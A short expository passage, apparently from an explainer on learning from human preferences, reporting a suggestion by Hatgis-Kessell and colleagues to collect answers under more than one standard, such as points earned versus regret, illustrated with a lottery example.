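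Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately collect answers under more than one standard. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it if the standard is points earned, but buying the ticket was a mistake in either case if the standard is regret. An observer with both answers knows more about the person than an observer with only one, and doesn't have to train anybody to switch standards.
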